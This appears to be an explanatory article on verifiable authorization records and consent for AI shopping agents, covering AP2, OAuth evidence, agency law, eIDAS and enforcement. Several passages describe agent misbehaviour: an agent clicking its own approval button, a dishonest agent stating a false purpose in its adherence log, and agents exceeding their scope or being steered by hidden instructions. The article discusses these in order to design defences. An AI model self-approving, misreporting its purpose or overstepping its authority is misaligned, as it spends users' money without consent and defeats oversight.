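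The surface also has to ensure that a person gives the approval. A Biometric Update article points out that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. For riskier requests, the article recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check.

This is a practical problem for agents that operate a browser. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a flow in which the agent opens the approval page in the user's browser and the user clicks "Allow". If the agent can also click in that browser, it could approve its own request, even if the page runs on a server it can't access. The server would then record a button click at the correct time.

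### How people respond to permission requests

A trusted surface helps only if Ana reads it. In *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

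Long documents get little attention, though people may be more careful with a €400 booking than with a free game. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) describes a system he built for a consumer technology company to record exactly which terms of service each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. Someone reading 240 words a minute would get through at most 16 words in that time, too few to finish even "Book one refundable double room at hotel A, B or C, 14–17 December, for at most €400".

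More frequent requests can make this worse. Nelson warns that a malicious operator could send many micro-receipt requests in quick succession until the user approves them without reading. He recommends a minimum interval between requests, which would slow such an attack but wouldn't help with an honest agent that needs too many permissions. Every approval would still produce a valid signature, so the record would look the same whether or not Ana had read the request.

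#### Predicting the answer

Software could instead predict what Ana would answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Participants often allowed too much or too little. But their choices were fairly consistent within similar contexts and often resembled other participants' choices.

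The researchers built a predictor that combines a language model, given examples of a person's earlier decisions, with data on people who made similar choices. Its accuracy was 85.1% overall and 94.4% when limited to higher-confidence predictions. Without any history for the person, accuracy was 66.9%, and adding decisions from one to four earlier queries raised it by 10.8%.

These results are impressive for a study of preferences, but less reassuring for an assistant that acts on the predictions. If one errand required ten decisions and each prediction had an independent 94.4% chance of being right, the chance of getting all ten right would be

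0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

Real errors probably aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. The study was about data sharing, not purchases. Fewer participants were willing to let the assistant apply permissions automatically when it made mistakes.

A prediction is more defensible for giving a hotel Ana's name than for giving it her passport number. If a system does use one, the record should show that software predicted her permission, because a prediction based on her earlier choices is not an approval of this one. (Whether an approval counts as valid consent in law is a separate question.)

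### Letting the agent read the policy itself

Many of these problems arise from converting words into fields, so perhaps the agent should work from the original words. Suppose Ana says, "Somewhere quiet, unless that means a long walk to the venue, and nothing like last time." Last time, her room was above a nightclub. A capable assistant that knows this can follow the instruction quite well, but a structured record would lose most of it. Ana would probably want an ideal room for €401 with free breakfast, but a €400 ceiling would rule it out.

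The agent also has the advantage of interpreting Ana's words later. Whoever drafts the fields on Monday has to anticipate what will matter on Wednesday, when the agent will know which rooms are available. And if models can translate rules into policies with few errors, they should be able to apply the rules directly. An agent could explain every decision in a log.

Kadaboina's Anumati protocol develops part of this idea for an agent that accepts another service's terms, rather than for a person who gives an agent authority. The service publishes its terms as a list of claims. Each claim specifies an action, the data or other asset it concerns, and whether it is a permission, a prohibition or an obligation. The calling agent must record whether it understood each claim and whether it disputes it. Before each action, the agent adds an entry that cites the relevant claim and explains its decision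 in ordinary language.

Kadaboina distinguishes this "proof of adherence" from proof of acceptance, which shows only that someone agreed to a document. In his demonstration, a marketing agent accepted three prohibitions, including one on combining customer data for behavioural profiling. The system then blocked the agent's call to analyse data for that purpose, but allowed a second call for statistical analysis.

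The demonstration also shows the main weakness of relying on the agent's account. The first call failed because the agent stated the forbidden purpose, but a dishonest agent could have stated the permitted one and written a convincing explanation. Kadaboina acknowledges that the model relies on good faith and that an agent could record its understanding of a prohibition and then break it. He argues that such a record would at least be clearer evidence of wrongdoing than no record.

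The language model that interpreted the claims in the demonstration could produce a different consent record from the same document on another run, so Kadaboina recommends a deterministic parser or a stored interpretation for real use. The explanations are free text, which software can't reliably compare. They could help an auditor, but a hotel can't depend on them when deciding whether to accept a booking.

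Anumati's claims are structured too, so it doesn't support relying on prose alone. The agent's reading of Ana's words, like a model's judgement of relevance, should only narrow what the fields permit. The agent can reject a noisy hotel on the approved list. If it finds the €401 room, it should ask Ana, who can answer with one tap.

### Keeping the words with the fields

A record can also include the person's words without requiring the verifier to interpret them. Those words would help determine whether an error came from Ana's request, the assistant's interpretation or the screen. Liu and colleagues name the same three possible causes in their draft on agent operations.

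In the first version of that draft, from November 2025, the agent sent the user's own words to the authorization server in a signed credential, according to Liu and colleagues. The March 2026 version leaves those words out of the agent's proposal and makes a reference to the prompt, such as a hash, optional. One stated purpose of its audit trail is still to record what the user originally said, but without the optional reference, the trail begins with the agent's interpretation.

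A hash helps protect Ana's privacy because the hotel doesn't need to read her message. But someone could guess a short, predictable sentence and check whether its hash matches, so the software should add a long random value to the message before hashing it. Someone also has to keep the original message. If only the operator has it, the operator can make the hash useless by deleting the message, so Ana should get a copy.

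The hash should cover more than her first sentence, because she explained later that €400 was for the whole stay. Anyone who saw only the original request might conclude that the record was wrong. The assistant could gather the relevant messages into a short transcript and show it to her with the fields before she signs.

#### What the person saw

Under the draft on authorization evidence, after the user approves, the authorization server signs a record containing an identifier, the text shown on the approval screen, the user's action and the time. In Liu and colleagues' framework, which combines several OAuth extensions, one token carries both this evidence and a reference to the policy. An auditor could then compare the text the shopper saw with the rule the shop enforced, if the policy at the referenced address hasn't changed.

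The evidence can also include a label for how much the system interpreted the user's request:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| None | The user specifies a transfer of $100 to a particular account |
| Low | The system assumes a quantity of one and the saved address |
| Medium | "Cheap headphones" becomes a price ceiling of $50 |
| High | "Plan my trip to Tokyo" becomes flight, hotel and itinerary tasks |

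A label like this could prompt Ana to check the assistant's guesses before she approves. A list of the guesses would be more useful. The token's signature protects the label while it is inside the token, but the server's signature on the evidence doesn't cover it, so someone who took the evidence out of the token could change "high" to "none" without invalidating the server's signature.

Liu and colleagues define a confirmation as an explicit action by the user, but the values they recommend for that action include `implicit_consent`. A service could therefore produce signed evidence of a confirmation when the user had not clicked anything. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a dishonest server could fabricate the whole record.

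#### What the operator told the agent

The operator's standing instructions can change the result even if Ana's words and fields stay the same. For example, an instruction to prefer partner hotels could lead the assistant to choose the most expensive of her three hotels. If the instructions no longer match the hash in Ana's DRP receipt, the agent must stop and alert her.

The operator can include the full text in the receipt or store it elsewhere. Including it would help auditors but could expose confidential business information. Storing it elsewhere avoids this, but the user must still be able to obtain the text and check it against the hash.

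The comparison depends on getting the instructions the agent actually uses. Nelson's verification algorithm takes them as input, and normally only the operator can supply them. A dishonest operator could supply the old text for the check and give the agent new text, unless separate hardware measures what the agent runs. An honest operator may fail the check by accident. If its software adds the current date to the instructions, the hash changes at midnight and Ana's receipt stops working on Tuesday. The operator should keep such changing details outside the hashed text.

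DRP has no dedicated field for the user's own request. An implementation could put a hash of Ana's transcript in the optional `metadata` object, which her signature covers. Verifiers ignore metadata they don't recognize, which is safe as long as the transcript is only evidence and every limit in it also appears in the other fields.

The fields may still not match what Ana said. The hotel should follow the fields, because it has no reason to read her conversation with the assistant. In a dispute between Ana and the operator, the transcript should carry more weight than the fields. If it shows that she set a limit of €400 for the whole stay and the operator's software recorded €400 per night, the hotel can keep the €540 booking, and the operator has to explain the €140 over her limit.

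## What a record proves

Suppose the issuer had written €400 per night into Ana's record instead of €400 for the stay. In January she finds a €540 charge from hotel A on her card statement and complains that she never agreed to it. The hotel produces a validly signed record that allows the booking. Does this record show she consented?

### From a valid signature to consent

A valid signature shows that someone with access to a private key signed exactly these bytes, unless somebody has broken the algorithm. Getting from there to "Ana consented to this booking" takes five premises:

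| Premise | What cryptography contributes | How the premise could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The key was Ana's | A credential that ties the key to her name | The issuer gave the credential to someone else |
| Ana used it | Hardware that stops anyone copying the key | Her partner knows the PIN of her phone |
| She understood the text | Nothing | She tapped "Allow" after two seconds |
| The fields match the text | Proof of what both contained, if the signature covers both | The screen showed "€400" and the field means €400 a night |
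| The booking falls within the fields | Unaltered inputs, so anyone can repeat the check | The hotel labelled a prepaid room as refundable |

FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* makes the general point that an authenticated transaction is not necessarily an authorized one.

If the operator signs for its customers, as AP2 allows, the key isn't Ana's, so the hotel has to trust that the operator obtained her consent. If Ana signs with a credential from her bank, the hotel instead trusts the bank to guarantee the approval screen.

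Mastercard's Verifiable Intent addresses the second premise with a biometric step, which the FIDO Alliance says links the person to the agent's later purchase. This helps against a thief who has only the phone, but phones usually accept a PIN when the fingerprint fails. A fingerprint also doesn't show that Ana read the screen she was approving.

The last premise comes closest to proof, because an auditor can repeat the check on the same record and request. But the auditor can't tell from the signature whether the request described the room correctly, or whether the assistant had already used the record elsewhere.

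The argument needs all five premises, so

P(all five hold) ≤ min(*P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃, *P*₄, *P*₅)

If there is a 60% chance that Ana understood the screen, the record supports the conclusion with at most 60% probability, however strong the signature. Operators would therefore get better evidence by improving the approval screen than by using longer keys.

A missing record doesn't show that Ana refused, either. She may have approved the price in a phone call to the hotel.

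### Receipts and disputes

The authorization record describes what the assistant was allowed to do. To reconstruct what happened, AP2 adds signed receipts. The hotel has to return a checkout receipt whether it accepts or refuses the booking, and its payment processor does the same with a payment receipt. With the field names in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the hotel's receipt could be:

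```json
{
  "status": "Success",
  "iss": "https://lisbon-hotel.example",
  "iat": 1796825400,
  "reference": "<hash of the closed checkout mandate>",
  "order_id": "LX-20417"
}
```

The `iat` value is 14:10 UTC on Wednesday 9 December, in seconds since 1970.

Ana's complaint involves two mandates and two receipts, held by different companies. Whoever investigates joins them by their hashes:

checkout_hash = H(checkout signed by the hotel) = transaction_id

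reference in the checkout receipt = H(closed checkout mandate)

reference in the payment receipt = H(closed payment mandate)

If the `checkout_hash` in the checkout mandate matches the `transaction_id` in the payment mandate, the €540 payment belongs to this booking and no other. AP2's dispute rules also require the investigator to compute the checkout's hash independently and repeat the checks that the hotel and the payment processor should have made at the time.

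UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026) describes the checkout mandate as protection for the business and the payment mandate as protection for the funds. The signature on the checkout mandate covers the hotel's signature on the price and terms, so neither the hotel nor the assistant's operator can later claim that the hotel quoted a different price, such as €600 or €400.

AP2 concludes that, after these checks, the mandates are evidence of what the user and each of the other parties "saw". That claim is too strong for a purchase made while Ana was away, because she saw an open mandate on Monday and the assistant signed the closed ones on Wednesday.

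Ana may also have trouble getting the evidence. AP2 lists the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate and its receipt. The payment documents can come from the agent, the credential provider, the card network or the payment processor. Ana isn't on either list, so unless someone gave her copies, she has to ask a party to the dispute. AP2 suggests that software could one day use the transaction identifier to request the checkout mandate automatically. For now, it doesn't cover how the evidence is stored, retrieved or used to resolve disputes. Mastercard's specification doesn't cover dispute resolution either.

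The time on the receipt could matter if Ana withdrew her permission at 14:00 on Wednesday. AP2 requires a creation time in the checkout receipt, though it is optional in closed mandates. But the hotel writes the receipt's time itself, so it could accept the booking at 14:10, enter 13:58 and sign the receipt. A timestamp from an independent service would be better evidence.

### Contracts made by software

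A booking made by software can be a contract even if no human agreed to that particular booking, though Ana might argue otherwise. American law has addressed this since 1999, when a national commission on state laws completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Section 14 of the model act covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. In the version printed in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual.

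The section does little more than remove that objection. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction contracts terms*, the ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms, so the section doesn't settle whether Ana owes €400 or €540.

Every state and the District of Columbia has adopted UETA except New York, where Ana is, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule for electronic agents, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person who would owe the money. (Since the hotel is in Portugal, a court would first have to decide which country's law governs the booking.)

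UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and a party can prove this by any means, including evidence that a security procedure works. UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a person's tool, so if a company's computer automatically orders more stock, the order is the company's act.

Treating the assistant as a tool could leave Ana with less protection than if she had filled in the booking form herself. If she had typed 14 nights instead of 4, UETA might let her cancel, but only if the hotel's software gave her no chance to correct the error, she notified the hotel promptly, and she had not benefited from the booking. The comments limit this right to errors made by individuals, and mistakes by software fall under the general law of mistake.

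### Actual and apparent authority

Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, the issue is instead whether the assistant had authority to book at €540. Much of the American discussion relies on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that actual authority in agency law covers what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, as the agent reasonably understands them when it acts. In the paper's example, someone tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier although two others cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to choose that courier, given the urgency and the lack of further instructions.

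A verifier refuses any action that the fields of an authorization record don't allow. Suppose Ana tells a human agent to book a €392 room and the hotel adds €12 in city tax. The agent would probably have implied authority to accept the tax, unless Ana had made clear that €400 was an absolute limit. A verifier that counts the tax toward a €400 limit in the record would refuse the €404 total. So an action can exceed the record and still be within the agent's legal authority, and software that treats the record's limits as the limits of legal authority will sometimes be wrong.

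Apparent authority depends on what a third party, such as the hotel, reasonably believes. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains, in the context of customer-service chatbots, that the principal must do something that leads a reasonable customer to rely on the agent. In an example from Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a bar manager tells a drinks distributor that she may sign contracts for new products. Her word alone would ordinarily not be enough to create apparent authority, but the owner's act of making her manager might be.

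A record that Ana signed gives a hotel her own assurance that she will pay €540, while a statement from her booking agent gives it only the agent's assurance.

#### When the booking exceeds the record

If Ana signed a record that allowed €400 a night, the hotel can probably hold her to the €540, even though she meant €400 for the stay. The hotel relied on her own statement and had no reason to doubt it.

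Suppose the record correctly limits the stay to €400, and the hotel can see the limit but accepts a €540 booking. The hotel would find it hard to argue that it reasonably believed the assistant had authority to spend that much.

AP2 creates an intermediate case because it can keep the price limit from the hotel and leave that check to the credential provider. If the provider mistakenly releases the card details, the hotel has seen a valid checkout mandate and no sign of a €400 limit. Under the Restatement, a principal's private instructions to an agent don't normally defeat the reasonable belief that the agent has authority, if the person holding that belief doesn't know about the instructions. The hotel might therefore keep the money, leaving Ana to recover the excess from the provider. To avoid this, the checkout mandate could state that a price limit exists, without revealing the amount,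 and that someone else has to confirm the price is within it.

#### When Ana has withdrawn the record

Under the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has authority. If Ana withdraws her agent's authority at 14:00, she might therefore still be responsible for a booking that the hotel accepts at 14:10.

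Whether and how the hotel checked would probably matter a good deal. If it downloads a status list every hour, as the format specifies, and its last copy dates from 13:30, its belief looks reasonable. Its belief looks much less reasonable if Ana's DRP receipt set `revocationRequired` to true and the hotel skipped the check. Courts could end up using those settings to decide what a careful hotel would have done, although nobody designed them as legal standards.

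If Ana arrives on 14 December, learns that the price is €540 and stays for three nights without objecting, a court may also treat her conduct as approval of the booking after the fact, which lawyers call ratification.

#### Whether agency law applies at all

These rules fit AI agents awkwardly, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons and requires the agent to consent to it. Thomsons' *Agency Reimagined* points out that AI agents have no legal personality, so they can't owe duties or be sued. A human agent who exceeds their authority can owe the hotel money, but if the assistant does so, the loss has to fall on Ana, the operator, the hotel or another company in the payment chain.

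Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts will ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorized what it did. It is unclear who "deployed" Ana's assistant, since she gave it the task but the operator built and runs it.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests agency law as a guide to who is liable when a shopping agent exceeds its authority, but warns against treating software as a person. Desai and Riedl don't want courts to apply agency law directly either. They use it to identify harms that engineering should prevent. That seems right for people who design agents, but Ana and the hotel still need a rule for bookings that go wrong. If the assistant is Ana's tool, even a booking beyond what the record allows may count as her own act, but if courts borrow from agency law, the hotel may bear the loss because it ignored a limit it could see.

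### Electronic signatures under eIDAS

In the EU, the eIDAS regulation governs the legal weight of electronic signatures and distinguishes three levels. A court can't reject even a basic one merely because it is electronic. An "advanced" signature must identify the signer, be under the signer's control and reveal later changes to the document. Only a "qualified" signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a provider that meets the regulation's requirements.

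An ordinary passkey on Ana's phone doesn't meet the requirements for a qualified signature. A Portuguese court could still consider a record signed with the passkey, but the hotel might have to persuade the court that Ana signed it. Under the regulation, courts also presume that the time on a qualified timestamp is accurate and that the data it covers is unchanged. A qualified timestamp on the hotel's receipt would make it much harder for the hotel to backdate a booking.

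Neither a qualified signature nor a handwritten one shows that Ana understood what she signed. Courts usually hold people to documents they sign whether or not they read them, with exceptions such as fraud and unfair consumer terms. The record can therefore bind Ana legally even when it is weak evidence of what she wanted.

### A signed mandate and the EU AI Act

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) goes furthest in connecting a signed authorization record to European regulation. MANDATO is a proxy between an agent and its tools that checks every call against a mandate the principal has signed. The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent can't bypass it. The design follows the Italian law of mandate, in which one person acts in another's name, so that lawyers will recognize the terms.

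Article 12 of the AI Act concerns the automatic recording of events over the lifetime of a high-risk AI system. Racioppi argues that MANDATO's log would be complete because every call passes through the proxy. To make changes visible, each entry *r*ᵢ gets a hash that depends on the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Someone who changed €540 to €400 in one entry would have to recompute every later hash. An operator could do that, so MANDATO periodically has an outside service timestamp the current state of the log. Racioppi acknowledges that the operator could still alter entries made since the last timestamp. With hourly timestamps, up to an hour of entries would be exposed.

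Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to interrupt or override them. Each permission in a mandate has a class that determines whether the proxy lets the call through, asks a person to confirm it, or refuses it. The principal chooses the class and signs the mandate, so the mandate shows who allowed a kind of action to go ahead unattended. When the proxy asks for confirmation, the person sees the relevant clause of the mandate next to the call. Racioppi also provides for ratification, which adds a new signed entry to the log and leaves the original refusal in place.

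This mapping is still only a design. MANDATO is under construction, and the paper reports no measured results, only targets such as logging every call and adding no more than 5% to a typical tool's running time in 95% of automatic decisions. Racioppi calls the mapping indicative rather than legal advice, and says scholars and courts have yet to test the claim that signing a mandate is a legal act of delegation. Ana's hotel assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the mapping would matter more for an agent that helps decide who receives public benefits.

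### What the record reveals

The details that make a record useful as evidence also expose Ana's plans. Her record lists the dates when she will be away from home, the three hotels she would accept and the most she will pay.

Selective disclosure lets the assistant show a verifier only part of a signed record. Before signing, the software replaces each entry that the assistant might need to hide with a hash. Ana's list of hotels becomes:

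```json
"allowed": [
  { "...": "<hash 1>" },
  { "...": "<hash 2>" },
  { "...": "<hash 3>" }
]
```

The assistant keeps the original entries separately, each with a random value called a salt. To book at hotel A, it sends the signed record and this:

```json
["<salt>", { "id": "hotel-a", "name": "Hotel A" }]
```

The hotel hashes what it received, finds that the result matches the first hash, and knows that Ana approved hotel A. It can't read the other two entries, and the salts stop it from identifying them by guessing.

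The hotel can still see that there are two other entries and might guess that Ana had alternatives. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* therefore lets the trusted surface add decoys, which are hashes that don't correspond to anything. With seven decoys, the hotel would see ten hashes and couldn't tell how many were real.

Hiding entries makes a later dispute a little harder. If Ana wants to show in February that hotel B was also on her list, someone must still have that entry and its salt, and the operator may be the only one who does.

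#### What a history adds up to

Selective disclosure hides the options Ana didn't use, but each company still has to learn about the transaction it handles. The credential provider sees the payee and amount of every payment it approves. Even if one payment to a clinic may reveal little, payments to the same fertility clinic every two weeks probably reveal medical information Ana hasn't shared with her employer.

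Companies could also combine their records. In AP2's example of a user credential, the verifier receives the last four digits of the card, the card network and an identifier for the credential. If that identifier stays the same, two shops that compare their files can recognize the same customer. They can also do this with the assistant's public key if the assistant uses one key for every mandate. A new key for each errand would help, but the credential's identifier would have to change too. AP2's payment mandate also has an optional `risk_data` field for signals that the trusted surface collects. These may include details that make a person or device easier to recognize.

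The hash that links the two mandates in a dispute can link them equally well for someone building a profile of the user. AP2 notes that companies may share mandates under separate agreements, but it does not cover those agreements.

The operator can learn the most if it can read the agent's store, where an AP2 agent keeps the open mandate, the closed mandate and the receipt together after each successful purchase. After a year, it would know what Ana bought, what else she considered and how much more she would have paid. An operator that earns commission from hotels would have a use for that last figure. Encrypting the history with a key that only Ana holds would keep her evidence available without giving the operator a permanent archive.

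### Recording a limit and enforcing it

Even an accurate, verifiable record doesn't stop the assistant from attempting something the record doesn't authorize. The €400 limit works only where another system checks it before acting. If the assistant also has Ana's ordinary card number, it can book a €900 suite at a hotel that doesn't check authorization records. Her record will then help her only when she complains about the charge afterward.

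Suppose the operator tests a new model for the assistant and finds that it doesn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. A clearer record of that scope would make the violations easier to identify, but it would not make the model comply.

AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from manipulating an agent. Monitoring agents and punishing violations is a poor substitute for preventing violations. *Governing AI Agents*, by Noam Kolt, warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

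The limit therefore has to be built into whatever the agent needs to act. MANDATO does this by making its proxy the only route to the tools. For Ana, the credential provider could issue a card number that works once, at one of her three hotels, for at most €400. If the assistant has no other way to pay, the card limit holds even at a hotel that never reads her record.
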